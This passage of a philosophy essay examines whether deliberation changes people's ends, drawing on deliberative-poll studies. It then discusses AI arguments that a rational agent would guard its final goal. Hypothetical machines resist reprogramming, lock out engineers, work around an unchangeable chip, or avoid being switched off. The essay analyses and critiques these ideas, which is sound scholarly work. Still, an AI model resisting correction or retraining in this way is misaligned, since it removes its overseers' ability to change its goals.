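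Klosko also has a moral objection, which would hold even if people had the time. Freedom from domination by officials is valuable, but so are the things people would have to give up for it. In a free society, many will reasonably prefer their families, their work or their gardens to public meetings. Richardson asks such people to revise the ends of their own lives as well as their ends for public policy. Klosko concludes that the most one can probably do is extend the existing requirements for public notice and open rule-making.

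Richardson's practical proposals are closer to this than his ideals suggest. He retains voting, and he retains elected representatives partly because they have expertise that most citizens lack. A town that adopted his approach would not need every resident to study the forest. A few dozen could meet the trustees on three evenings while the others read a page in the local newspaper. However, the fewer people take part, the fewer revise their ends, and the rest are in the position of Ana's nine hundred members. In large societies, Klosko's objection is therefore strong against the hope that citizens in general will reach deep compromises, but it has little force against two trustees, a family or a hospital ethics committee, whose members will spend the time together anyway.

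### Who does the revising

Even two people may revise their ends unequally. Suppose again that Ben has more to lose than Ana if the talks fail. In a bargain, he would have to accept worse terms, but he would know they were worse and could ask for more when his position improved. If he revised his end under the same pressure, he would come to want what he was going to get and would no longer have a complaint. In this respect, a deep compromise can be worse for the weaker party than a bargain.

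The test with the path would not reveal the problem. If Ben sincerely no longer wants people to go north of the stream, he will leave that part closed even after he becomes the stronger party. Someone who has merely grown used to an arrangement will also keep to it, so one has to examine how the change came about. Ben can ask whether his memory of the gamekeeper, the case that moved him, would have moved him as much if Ana had been the one with more to lose. He can talk it over with people who don't depend on her. It also matters whether Ana has revised anything herself, but equal revision would not prove the result fair, since one of them may have begun with a more reasonable end.

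Who takes part also matters. Klosko reports that the political scientist Ian Shapiro criticized public deliberations in Oregon in the early 1990s about which medical treatments the state should pay for. The rationing would affect only poor people below retirement age, and few of them took part. Shapiro adds that the legislation settled disagreements mostly by allocating more money, and that its ranking of treatments had no clear relation to the deliberators' conclusions. If the people with most at stake are absent, the others may revise their ends conscientiously and still leave out what matters most.

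Richardson calls for fair procedures as well as truth-seeking ones, and he can say that a revision Ben made only because he was weak did not come from reasoning together. That reply is correct as a definition, but it gives people little help in recognising such revisions, which may feel like any other change of mind to the person who makes them.

### Fair compromise without new ends

If changing one's ends carries these risks, people might do better to discuss their reasons and leave their ends alone. Spang (2021), in *Why a Fair Compromise Requires Deliberation*, describes how this could work. She argues that a compromise is fair when the side with more at stake concedes proportionately less. Someone has a great deal at stake if the question touches her identity or central moral principles, and little if it merely interests her. If the stream mattered three times as much to Ana as to Ben,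 on one simple reading she should concede a third as much there as he does.

To apply this standard, the parties must first understand each other's reasons, then judge from them what each has at stake, and only then decide who should concede what. Spang thinks bargaining is unsuitable at every step because it rewards bluffing and threats, whereas the aim of deliberation is mutual understanding. The Loop's *For a fair compromise, don't negotiate, deliberate* adds that unfair compromises often break down when one side discovers the unfairness, and can leave the parties more distrustful than before.

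None of this requires anyone to change an end. Spang discusses an example from Philippe Van Parijs in which two people each want a whole cake and agree that it would be fair to cut it in half. Van Parijs calls this a consensus, but Spang calls it a compromise because each of them still wants the whole cake. openDemocracy's *The purpose of deliberative democracy* recommends an "economy of moral disagreement", in which citizens justify their policies with reasons that reject as little as possible of the position they oppose. Ana could argue for closing the north on the grounds that walkers disturb the owls, which Ben can accept, rather than on the grounds that people spoil whatever they touch. She would be showing him respect while still disagreeing with him.

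Spang's argument shows that people can deliberate seriously and fairly without deep compromise. But her procedure depends on more thinking about ends than it seems to. Before Ana can say what she has at stake in the path, she has to know whether a path makes a forest less wild. She has a great deal to lose on one version of her end and almost nothing on the other. Ben cannot work out a proportionate concession until she chooses a version, and she could gain an advantage by choosing the more demanding one. This difficulty doesn't arise in the cake example because each person already knows what it is to want all of the cake.

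A deep compromise also helps when something new comes up. Suppose a school asks to build a small wooden shelter by the stream. Trustees who had made a fair but bare compromise would have to assess the stakes and negotiate concessions again. But if Ana now seeks a forest that can renew itself, and Ben seeks one from which nobody is unequally shut out, they can start by asking whether the shelter would stop anything from growing and whether every child could reach it.

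This is a reason to hope for deep compromise, but not to demand it. Ana should not revise an end out of regard for someone whose own end is to humiliate his neighbours, and a pacifist on a defence committee may rightly accept its decisions without changing her convictions. In such cases, a bare compromise lets people live together without pretending to agree. They can use Spang's standard to judge whether its terms are fair, if each has worked out what her own end requires.

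## What happens to people's preferences when they deliberate

A deep compromise requires people to revise what they seek for its own sake. Whether they do this when they talk is partly an empirical question, and political scientists have measured how people's views change in organised discussions. At least four things can change, and they are easy to confuse. Suppose the town holds a meeting about Ana and Ben's forest. A resident might learn that walkers don't disturb the owls, which changes a factual belief. She might start to rank the walking reserve above the split. She and her neighbours might come to agree on what the issue is, for example how far people should alter the forest rather than who pays for it, while still disagreeing about the answer. Or she might come to want something different for its own sake. Researchers have measured the first three changes much better than the fourth.

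### Single-peaked preferences

Agreement on what the issue is can prevent majority cycles like the one among Carla, Dov and Ema. The three options form a line from the most closed forest to the most open: closing, splitting, opening. A person's ranking is single-peaked on this line if she has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they lie from it in either direction. Carla's ranking (closing, splitting, opening) and Dov's (splitting, opening, closing) are single-peaked. Ema's (opening, closing, splitting) is not, because she likes the middle option least.

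A group's preferences are single-peaked if the options can be arranged on one line so that every member likes an option less the further it lies from their favorite in either direction. If three voters each rank a different one of three options last, no arrangement makes their preferences single-peaked, because the middle option can never come last in a single-peaked ranking, and whichever option is in the middle comes last for one of them.

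If Ema now decides that a half-open forest is better than a closed one, she ranks opening first, splitting second and closing last, and all three rankings are single-peaked. Splitting beats closing with the votes of Dov and Ema, and beats opening with the votes of Carla and Dov, so there is no cycle. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that there is never a cycle when an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences. When the voters are lined up by their favourites, the middle voter's favourite beats every other option. Against an option to its left, she and everyone to her right vote for it, which makes a majority, and the same reasoning applies to options on its right. The voters need not agree on what to do, and Carla, Dov and Ema still have three different favourites.

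Large groups almost never reach full single-peakedness, so List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, measure how close they come:

S = m / n

where n is the number of people and m is the largest number whose rankings are single-peaked on the same line. Before Ema changed her mind, any two of the three voters fitted on some line, so S was 2/3, the lowest possible value for three options without ties. Afterwards it was 1.

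Miller (1992) argued that discussion tends to make preferences single-peaked, and List and colleagues describe how this could happen. People discussing electricity might first come to see the choice as one between cost and the environment. They might then learn that coal is cheap and dirty, gas is cleaner but more expensive, and wind is the cleanest and most expensive. Finally, each would pick a favourite and rank the others by their distance from it. These steps concern what the issue is, what the facts are, and how to rank the options, and none of them requires anyone to acquire a new end.

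### Evidence from deliberative polls

Much of the evidence comes from deliberative polls, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed. The organisers interview a random sample of the public and send the participants balanced briefing papers. The participants then meet for a weekend, when they discuss the issues in moderated small groups and can question panels of experts. At the end, they answer the initial interview questions again.

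List and colleagues analysed nine of these polls, each with between 132 and 343 participants. The polls covered 13 issues, including electricity supply in Texas, the Australian head of state, and an airport in New Haven, Connecticut. On average, S rose by 0.10. It rose by 0.13 on the ten issues that had received little or moderate public attention, and hardly changed on the three that were already prominent. The largest rise, from 0.52 to 0.80, was on whether the towns around New Haven should share revenue from property taxes.

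These rises did not occur because people came to agree on the best option, as Ian Shapiro would have expected. Agreement on first choices increased on only four of the 13 issues, and on average it fell slightly. On tax sharing, participants' first choices were about as scattered after the weekend as before. But people changed their rankings. By the end, the option that would have beaten every other in a majority vote had changed on eight issues.

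Participants also learned facts, with the share of factual questions they answered correctly rising by an average of 22 percentage points. S rose by 0.15 among those who knew more at the end, but by only 0.05 among the rest. List and colleagues take this as evidence that participants were thinking and not just copying rankings from politicians. The evidence is suggestive, but people who learn facts quickly may also be quick to pick up a party's position.

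Three of the Texas polls also asked participants to rank broad goals, which are the closest thing to ends in this research. In all three, deliberation changed which goal would beat each of the others in a majority vote. In one poll, 83 people ranked using renewable resources first before deliberating, and 37 did afterward, while the number whose top goal was avoiding dependence on any one resource rose from 34 to 104. In another, the winning goal changed from using renewable resources to maintaining environmental quality.

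These changes may not be changes of ends, since few people want renewable energy for its own sake. Someone who moved from renewable energy to environmental quality may have cared about the environment all along and learned that there were other ways to protect it. In both polls, the winning policy changed from building wind and solar plants to conserving energy, which fits this explanation. A ranking of goals also leaves out what people mean by them. A participant could rank environmental quality first both times, even if she had changed her mind about what a good environment is.

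### Separating the discussion from the rest of the weekend

Participants in a deliberative poll read briefing papers, chat with their families and listen to experts, so a change in their views need not come from discussion. Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, used the New Haven poll to find out how much the weekend's sessions contributed. They randomly assigned small groups to discuss either tax sharing or the airport first, and then had them switch. Participants answered the questions when they were recruited, after the first session, and at the end. The values of S for tax sharing were:

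| Order of discussion | At recruitment | After the first session | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax sharing first (68 people) | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Airport first (64 people) | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.84 |

In each half of the sample, most of the increase came in the period when people discussed tax sharing. Their attitudes followed the same pattern. On a scale from −1 to 1, those who discussed tax sharing first moved 0.31 away from local control and towards voluntary or state-encouraged sharing by the middle of the weekend. The others did not move until they discussed it, and then they moved 0.32. The changes on the airport were smaller, and the order of discussion made no clear difference. The main local newspaper had run 74 articles on the airport in the previous year but had mentioned revenue sharing only seven times, so many people had probably thought about the airport already.

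The experiment shows that the sessions themselves changed people's views on tax sharing. It does not fully separate the effect of discussion from the effect of information, because each session included both small-group talk and questions to experts. By the middle of the weekend, scores on factual questions about tax sharing had risen by 40 percentage points among people who discussed it first, compared with 6 points among the others.

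Farrar and colleagues suggest two ways deliberation could change attitudes. People may connect their attitudes more accurately to values and interests they already have, as the fixed-preference model predicts. Or they may redefine their interests and weigh their values differently, perhaps because they start thinking about the wider public. The researchers propose that the first process should make people's attitudes easier to predict from facts such as income, which stand in for their interests, while the second should make them harder to predict. This test could detect the change in a homeowner who begins to care about schools in the next town, but it would miss the change in Ana, because her income never had much to do with what she meant by "wild".

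### Whether preferences come to fit values

Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2024), in *How Deliberation Happens*, come closer to measuring the relation between people's values and their choices. They ask participants to sort 20 to 40 statements about an issue by how strongly they agree with them, and to rank a handful of policies. For every pair of participants, they calculate how similar the two are in their views of the statements, and how similar they are in their rankings. Both figures are correlations, which run from −1 for opposite answers to 1 for identical ones. If a pair's correlations are c for the statements and r for the rankings, the pair's inconsistency is

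|c − r| / √2

which is its distance from the line on which the two are equal. The smaller these distances are across the group, the higher its score on what Niemeyer and colleagues call the Deliberative Reason Index. Two people with correlations of 0.8 on the statements and 0.2 on the policies are about 0.42 from the line. Two people with −0.3 on both are exactly on it. They disagree about what to do to the same degree as they disagree about what matters.

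One of their cases resembles the trustees' problem. Twelve citizens in Far North Queensland spent four days considering a rough road through the Daintree rainforest. The options ranged from surfacing it with bitumen to closing it and restoring the land. At first, the jurors agreed much more about the statements than about the policies, and the group scored −0.07. By the end it scored 0.49, and they largely agreed on what to do. Niemeyer and colleagues attribute the early disagreement to campaigners on both sides, whose misleading claims had divided people with a lot in common. If they are right, the jurors found out which policies suited concerns they already shared, which makes the case good evidence for the value of deliberation but poor evidence that it changes ends.

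The score rose in 16 of the 19 forums that Niemeyer and colleagues studied. In Uppsala, it rose by 0.19 and 0.24 in two groups that deliberated, and fell by 0.12 in a control group of 20 people who only answered the surveys. The score rose most where organisers spent time on group building at the start, for example by letting participants write their own rules for the discussion. This preparation helped most on complex issues.

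But the statements mix values with beliefs. One about the rainforest was that erosion from the road was permanently damaging coral reefs, and another was that nobody should develop World Heritage areas. So a higher score does not show whether people changed their beliefs, their values or their rankings. A juror could have changed her ranking to fit her values, or her values to fit a ranking she already liked. The second kind of change might be rationalisation, or it might be the revision "from both ends" that Richardson recommends.

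The index also counts some reasonable agreements as inconsistent. Ana and the neighbour who cares only about quiet both made closing the forest their first choice, but for different reasons. Their rankings would be similar but their views of the statements would differ, which would lower the group's score even though neither had made a mistake.

### Statements written by a machine

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested a different kind of deliberation, in which participants in the United Kingdom never spoke to each other. Each member of a group of about five wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A system of language models, named the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, drafted statements that the whole group might endorse. The members ranked the drafts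 and wrote criticisms of the winner, and the system wrote revised versions.

The system chooses which drafts to show by predicting how each member would rank them and holding a simulated election, so it aggregates predicted preferences. But many participants changed their positions. Tessler and colleagues measured a group's agreement as the gap between the percentages on either side of the question, and this gap widened by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23 to 39 per cent. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time.

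In 75 other groups, participants read and rated each other's opinions without mediation, and their agreement did not change. This is some evidence against simple conformity, since these people also learned what the others thought. But a polished statement of the group's view may put more pressure on a dissenter than several separate opinions do. The initial majority grew in about 30 per cent of discussions and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent. Tessler and colleagues reply that the revised statements gave minority opinions more weight than their share of the group, and that groups did not move further towards the majority when more of the statements leaned towards the majority view.

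They also ran an online assembly of 200 people representative of the British population. The proportion who wanted to reduce the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and the proportion who wanted to make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Views on Brexit did not change. The assembly heard no experts, so participants had fewer chances to learn new facts than in a deliberative poll, though they may have learned some from other participants' opinions. Because the questions were about policies, someone who came to favour fewer prisoners may have changed her view of what punishment is for, or only her view of whether prison works. A later essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, notes that researchers have done relatively little empirical work on how well language models support deliberation.

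### Polarization, conformity and absent people

Discussion can also push people apart. In group polarization, people who already lean the same way talk to one another and end up with more extreme views. If ten residents who mildly favour roads meet without anyone who opposes them, each may hear nine new arguments for roads and none against.

Deliberative polls make polarization less likely by mixing people at random and giving them balanced information. In *The "America in One Room" experiment*, Levine discusses a poll in which 523 American voters deliberated for several days. The most polarizing proposals generally lost support, as Republicans turned away from those on the right and Democrats from those on the left. In *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019) applied a new statistical measure of persuasion to small groups in a large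 randomised experiment. These studies show that polarization is avoidable. But Farrar and colleagues point out that people ordinarily discuss politics mostly with others like themselves, so these results may not hold for conversations in a bar or an online forum.

According to a summary by PoliSciData, Soroush Rafiee Rad and Olivier Roy found in 2021 that deliberation among strongly biased participants can produce irrational group preferences. Deliberation could then create the cyclic rankings it is supposed to prevent.

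A group can seem to reason better because people give in or leave. Niemeyer and colleagues mention a citizens' assembly in British Columbia whose members came under pressure to join a consensus because a united assembly would have more influence on a referendum. They argue that conformity usually lowers a group's score on their index, since people who give in on a policy without changing their other views become less consistent. However, in one of their forums, on climate change, the firmest sceptics left once they realised that they would not prevail, and the group's score improved after they had gone. The score could improve in this way without anyone changing their ends.

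Shapiro criticised the Oregon deliberations on health-care rationing, which raise a similar problem. A survey of the participants might have found growing agreement, but it would have left out most of the poor people whom the rationing affected. Extra money settled most of the disagreements, and it could have done so without changing anyone's ends. Likewise, if the trustees could afford a second forest, Ana could keep one wild and Ben could open the other.

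### How deliberation and voting can help each other

John Dryzek and Christian List argue in *Social choice theory and deliberative democracy* (2003) that the two traditions in the title are compatible. In their view, Arrow's theorem and similar results identify the conditions under which groups can decide meaningfully, and deliberation can help bring those conditions about. Many people had instead taken these results to show that the collective decisions deliberative democrats want are impossible or meaningless. Arrow required a rule to work for every combination of rankings. If discussion brings people's rankings closer to single-peakedness, the combinations that cause cycles under majority voting become less likely.

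The argument also applies to insincere voting. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that any rule other than dictatorship that always picks a single winner from three or more possible outcomes sometimes gives a person a reason to misreport her preferences. But if preferences are single-peaked and the group adopts the middle voter's favourite, nobody has such a reason. Carla already wants the forest more closed than the middle voter does, so exaggerating her preference changes nothing. She could change the result only by pretending to want the forest more open than the middle voter does, which would move the result away from what she wants.

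Aldred (2004), in a comment with the same title, agreed that much of the supposed conflict was illusory but criticised some details. In response, Dryzek and List (2004) defended their use of Arrow's conditions and conceded that their discussion of independence was somewhat ambiguous. Relying on single-peakedness also has a drawback because, as List notes, a rule that fails for some combinations of preferences is not robust to pluralism. Ema may have had a good reason for ranking the split last, such as that half a forest is too small to be wild or worth visiting. A facilitator who pressed her to change her ranking to get an orderly vote would be treating a reasonable view as a fault.

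Their argument convincingly explains how talking and voting can work together. It does not settle whether people reason about ends, because it requires only that their rankings change in a certain way. Ema could have moved the split up her ranking without changing her ends, because she learned that all the owls live in one half of the forest.

### Detecting a change of ends

Researchers can assign people to groups at random to show that deliberation caused a change in rankings. To show that it changed ends, they would also have to rule out that people only learned facts. They could give two groups of residents the same information about the forest and let only one group discuss it. They could ask everyone, before and afterwards, whether they would still want a wild forest if it did nothing for the town, and how they would judge cases that the discussion had not covered, such as whether a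 spruce plantation that nobody visits is wild. If only the people who had talked changed their answers, the information could not explain the difference. Interviewing everyone again a year later would help to distinguish a lasting change from a wish to please the group.

Facts that came up only in the discussion could still explain some of the difference, so the researchers would need to record the discussion and test what people learned from it. They would also need to read people's reasons, because they could not tell from a resident's answer about the plantation whether she had discovered, specified or replaced her end.

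## Why an agent with a fixed final goal would keep it

The people in these studies could have changed what they seek for its own sake, though researchers can't yet tell whether they did. Some theorists of artificial intelligence (AI) argue that a fully rational agent would not change its final goal. They think an agent has a reason to keep whatever final goal it has and to stop others from changing it. If they are right, an agent that reasoned well would often protect its ends from the kind of revision Richardson recommends.

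### The argument step by step

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, describes an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. It then works against everything it used to want, so while it still loves books it has a reason to guard against such a change. Omohundro gave the talk in 2008 to present his paper *The Basic AI Drives*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls the same idea goal-content integrity. The argument has four steps:

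1. The agent has a final goal that concerns the future, and it chooses whatever action it expects to serve that goal best.
2. It judges the option of changing its goal in the same way, by the goal it has now.
3. If its goal changes, it will later act for the new goal, and so will probably do less for the present one.
4. It therefore has a reason to keep its final goal and to prevent others from changing it.

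The conclusion concerns only final goals. Bostrom expects an intelligent agent to change its instrumental goals routinely as it learns.

Suppose Ana and Ben buy a planting machine whose only final goal is to plant as many oaks as possible over the next ten years. It can plant 100 oaks or 160 birches a year. An engineer offers to widen its goal so that birches count as much as oaks. With the wider goal, it would plant only birches, because it can plant them faster.

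| Choice | What it plants | Value by the present goal | Value by the wider goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the goal | 1,000 oaks | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Accept the wider goal | 1,600 birches | 0 | 1,600 |

The machine compares the two choices using its present goal, so it refuses the change. It can predict that after the change it would be satisfied with the birches and would refuse to change back, but neither fact matters under its present goal. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), a chess robot resists a programmer who wants it to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

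If there is a 20 per cent chance that the engineer will make the change without asking, the expected number of oaks falls from 1,000 to 0.8 × 1,000 = 800. The machine would therefore give up as many as 200 oaks, or two years' work, to lock the panel and prevent the change.

Most of the argument depends on the second step. An agent that judged each future by the goal it would have at the time would prefer the wider goal, by 1,600 to 1,000, and would rate a goal that counted every blade of grass higher still. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) conclude that an agent's ability to rewrite itself is harmless only if the agent foresees the effects and judges the future by its current utility function. It is not obvious that a rational agent must judge this way. Pettigrew argues that people should give weight to the values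 of their future selves. If the machine did this, and gave its later self more than 62.5 per cent of the weight, it would accept the wider goal, since 0.625 × 1,600 = 1,000.

### When an agent would change its goal anyway

Bostrom allows for several exceptions. If other agents can inspect an agent's goals, they may refuse to deal with it unless keeping its promises is one of its final goals, which may give it a reason to adopt that goal. It may also gain by adopting a different goal that others want it to have. It may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming the kind of agent that acts out of compassion. Finally, part of its utility function may not be worth the memory it takes up. If the machine's goal included detailed instructions for palm trees, it could delete them.

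Omohundro adds that an agent may accept a partial change to its goal to avoid something worse. If the trustees will scrap the machine unless it accepts a goal that divides its time equally between oaks and birches, it can expect 500 oaks by agreeing and none by refusing. He also credits Carl Shulman with the idea that an agent might deter attacks by giving itself a desire for revenge, even when revenge would set back its other goals, and letting its enemies know.

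In most of these cases, the agent changes its goal as a means to the goal it already has, without concluding that the new goal is better. Ana would be doing the same if she took a pill to make herself like roads because Ben had offered her a second forest. The exception is the agent that wants to become compassionate, which has what Schmidtz calls a maieutic end, an end it can achieve only by acquiring other ends. Bostrom suggests that some people who decide to have children are like this. They may not yet value the child for its own sake, but they want to become people who do.

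### Being unable to change and having a reason not to

Having a reason to keep a goal is different from being unable to change it. The chess robot can change its goal, even though it has a reason to keep it. A thermostat cannot change its own setting, but it has no reason to protect that setting and does not resist when someone turns the dial.

An agent may have a reason to change its goal but be unable to. If the planting machine's goal were on a chip that nobody could rewrite, the machine could not accept the trustees' offer, and they would scrap it. It might look for a way around the chip, such as building a second machine with the goal they want. Omohundro similarly thinks that an intelligent system will treat barriers to self-improvement as problems to solve. So a goal can be fixed by how the agent is built, or by a policy of keeping it that the agent has reason to follow, and Bostrom's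 argument supports only the policy.

### Four agents with different kinds of goal

The phrase also covers agents whose goals leave them with different things to work out. Suppose the trustees consider four machines to manage the forest:

| Agent | Its goal for the forest | What it has to work out besides how to act |
|---|---|---|
| Complete utility function | A number for every possible state of the forest | Nothing |
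| Unchangeable but vague goal | "Keep the forest wild", in words it cannot alter | What counts as wild |
| Uncertain goal | Whatever Ana wrote in a sealed envelope | What she wrote |
| Goals that respond to reasons | For now, a wild forest | What wildness is, and whether to seek it |

A machine with a complete utility function has nothing left to specify about its goal, because the goal already covers every case. It has a number for each way of restoring the plantation, unlike Ana in the model by London and Mohseni. It can learn from Ben that walkers disturb the owls, but not how bad that is, because its utility function already determines this.

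Such a machine would be hard to build. Even if only three hundred yes-or-no facts about the forest mattered, there would be 2³⁰⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The machine could not store a number for each state, so it would need a rule, such as "count the oaks", and someone would have to decide whether seedlings count as oaks. *Fully Autonomous AI* (Totschnig, 2020) cites the physicist Max Tegmark's observation that a truly well-defined goal would specify how all the particles in the universe should be arranged at some time.

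The argument for preserving goals applies only as far as a goal is already definite. It gives a machine with the fixed goal "keep the forest wild" a reason to resist anyone who would make it want a car park. But the machine cannot use the argument to decide whether "wild" means "entered by nobody" or "without lasting human alteration". To tell which version would serve its present goal less well, it would need to know what that goal requires, and that is what it is trying to decide.

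A machine that is uncertain of its goal has reason to stop Ben from swapping the envelope and to find out what is inside. *Machines learning values* (Petersen 2020) discusses an agent of this kind that Bostrom favours. It gives each possible utility function a probability of being the right one, and acts on the weighted average while it gathers evidence. The evidence changes its beliefs about the goal without changing the goal itself. If the envelope contained a complete utility function, the machine would only have to discover it. But if Ana's note says "keep it wild", the machine will still have to specify the goal after reading the note.

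A machine whose goals respond to reasons is most like Ana as Richardson describes her. It may resist having its goals changed by a drug or a hacker, since neither gives it a reason, and still consider an argument that the spruce plantation isn't wild. A defender of the preservation argument will say that this machine must have a deeper standard for telling good reasons from bad ones, and that this standard is its real final goal.

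### Goals that a better picture of the world undermines

Even a complete utility function can develop gaps. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent that learned classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it comes to accept quantum physics, it may find no clearly defined atoms in its new picture of the world, and its utility function will then not apply to anything. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the agent's picture of what exists.

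His remedy is to translate the goal. Let *U* be the utility function over the states *r* in the old picture. For each state *s* in the new picture, a map φ gives the probabilities with which *s* corresponds to the various old states. The agent then values *s* at

U_new(s) = Σ φ(r | s) × U(r), summed over the old states r

To find φ, de Blanc also uses a second map, from the old states to the new ones. He looks for the pair of maps that lets each picture best reproduce the other's predictions about what actions will do and what the agent will observe.

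He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent then learns that there are five places. The best map he found matches the old ends to the new ends, so the agent should still go to the right-hand end, as most people would expect. The new middle place corresponds to the old second place with probability 0.503 and to the old third place with probability 0.496.

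Suppose the agent had instead wanted to stand in the second place from the left. With the same map, the new second place is worth 1 and the new middle place is worth about 0.5. The old goal didn't imply that the middle of a longer corridor would be half as good. That number comes from de Blanc's method, which he calls ad hoc and which is too slow for large models.

Bostrom mentions de Blanc's work in a footnote as a case in which an agent changes how it represents its goal. That description fits the end of the corridor, where one translation is clearly best. It fits the middle less well, because several translations are reasonable there and the old goal doesn't determine which one preserves it.

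Defining the goal in terms of what the agent perceives avoids the problem, since the agent's possible perceptions stay the same when its theories change. De Blanc rejects this because people who build an agent usually care about its effects on the world. The trustees want a wild forest, and a machine whose goal was only for its camera to show one could meet that goal by hanging a photograph in front of the lens.

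De Blanc notes that people also face ontological crises. If an ecologist showed Ana that farmers had grazed cattle in every part of the forest for centuries, she could no longer think of wild places as ones that had never been altered. She might then ask what she had valued in the places she thought were untouched. De Blanc's map uses only the structure of the two pictures, so it leaves out why the goal mattered.

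### Petersen on learning complex goals

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that any agent with a truly complex goal must reason about that goal. His example is Bostrom's imaginary AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Its programmers would have to decide whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that nobody could use because the AI had turned all the paper and people into clips. They could not answer every such question in advance, so the AI would have to answer some itself.

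Petersen then considers what he calls Hume's dilemma. If the AI changes its final goal because the goal falls short of some standard, that standard seems to have been its real final goal. If it changes the goal without a standard, the change is arbitrary and the AI has learned nothing. Petersen answers that the AI can specify its goal by looking for coherence among its beliefs and aims. He thinks coherence is substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal.

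In his 2020 paper, Petersen says that one could call maximal coherence the agent's true, fixed goal and the final standard for its decisions. He notes that Richardson would disagree, but he doubts Richardson's idea of a sovereign deliberator because people are biological machines and some algorithm must settle their choices. But an algorithm can settle a choice without having coherence as its goal, just as Ana's brain can settle what she thinks about the sheepfold without her aiming at coherence. Even if coherence were a fixed goal, the argument for preserving goals would give the agent a reason to protect coherence, the standard by which it revises everything else, but no general reason to protect its current idea of wildness.

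Petersen also warns of "thinkful wishing", adjusting what one wants to match what one has. A machine that may decide for itself what "wild" means could decide that the spruce plantation is wild and stop work. The doctor's convenient reinterpretation of what she owes her son works the same way, except that a machine that worked only by coherence might have nobody like the son to object.

Petersen argues more broadly that a superintelligent AI with complex goals would probably be ethical. Part of his argument uses Hortense, a character from the philosopher Sharon Street who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays. To save on anaesthetic, Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday, knowing that on the day she will be horrified and try to cancel. To go through with it, she would have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen infers that a coherent agent must cooperate with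 its future selves. He adds that because software can split and copy itself, an AI will see no sharp line between its future selves and other agents that inherit its goals. He thinks it will also see its designers as earlier agents in the same series and take their purposes into account.

The weakest step in Petersen's argument is the one back to the designers. An agent has a reason to influence its future selves because they can still affect whether its goal is achieved. Its designers' purposes matter to it only if its own goal is open and their purposes help to specify it. The machine that has to keep the forest wild could reasonably ask why Ana wanted this, but the machine that counts oaks may have no reason to care that Ben hoped to sell the timber, even if it knows he did. Petersen accepts that his argument may not apply to an AI with a simple, precise goal, such as making objects of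 a given alloy, shape and size. He puts the chance that superintelligent AIs would automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent.

### Totschnig on goals and understanding

Totschnig thinks Petersen's exception is unnecessary because no goal is completely precise. Scientists define the metre as the distance light travels in a vacuum in a certain fraction of a second, and they define the terms in that definition using other terms. All these definitions depend on current theories. If those theories turn out to be wrong, the agent must reinterpret its goal. Someone today whose orders mentioned phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things released, would have to decide whether to follow the orders as the writer understood them or as the writer would have understood them with modern chemistry.

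A defender of fixed goals can reply that the goal still has the same wording and the agent only understands it better. Totschnig answers that nobody can predict how a superhuman AI will understand the world, so in practice it would decide for itself what its goal was. He probably overstates how much a new understanding usually changes. When scientists redefined the metre in 1983, everyday measurements stayed the same. New theories also often leave old measurements almost intact, though they are less likely to leave a goal such as "serve humanity" intact. Totschnig admits that his estimate of how far an AI's understanding would shift is speculative.

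He also argues that an AI with general intelligence would understand what goals are, and so would know that a goal has authority only if some value supports it. He concludes that the AI would pursue only goals it judged valid, and he regards this argument as incontrovertible.

But an agent can understand a standard without acting on it. An atheist can know what makes a prayer valid and still have no reason to pray. The planting machine might know that people expect goals to have justifications and still plant oaks. Totschnig needs the further premise that a general intelligence cannot pursue a goal it considers unsupported. Bostrom denies this, and he does not need Hume's theory of motivation to do so. He allows that there may be moral facts that move anyone who fully grasps them, but replies that an agent could be excellent at prediction and planning and still lack the ability to grasp them.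 Since Bostrom defines intelligence roughly as skill at prediction and planning, he and Totschnig partly disagree because they mean different things by "intelligence".

### Müller and Cannon on two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, use this difference as their main objection to the usual argument that AI could destroy humanity. The argument's first premise is that AI may become far more intelligent than people and escape their control. The second is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Müller and Cannon think the first premise requires general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on goals, while the second is true only of instrumental intelligence, or skill at achieving given goals.

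Müller and Cannon imagine a much-improved program for the board game Go. On the usual account, it can work out that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, and that it cannot win if someone switches it off. Since it must reason about more than the game to reach these conclusions, they ask why it could not also see that some things are more important than winning at Go.

The program probably could form that thought, but if it judged importance by its present goal, it would conclude that nothing is more important than winning. Müller and Cannon consider the suggestion that an agent might reflect on its goals and never revise them, and answer that people do sometimes revise theirs. The human cases show that an intelligent agent can revise its goals through reflection, but not that every intelligent agent must. The orthogonality thesis claims only that an agent with a given goal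 is possible.

Müller and Cannon's objection is stronger against the claim that any sufficiently intelligent agent will keep its goal. That claim would need a reason to think that an agent always reflects on its goals by the standard of its present one. One possible reason they mention is relativism, the view that no goal is better than any other, but they say supporters of the usual argument have not defended it. They also consider an AI that knows its goal is wrong but lacks the motivation to change it, and reply that an AI without motivation might not be dangerous.

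### Commitments that people say they cannot give up

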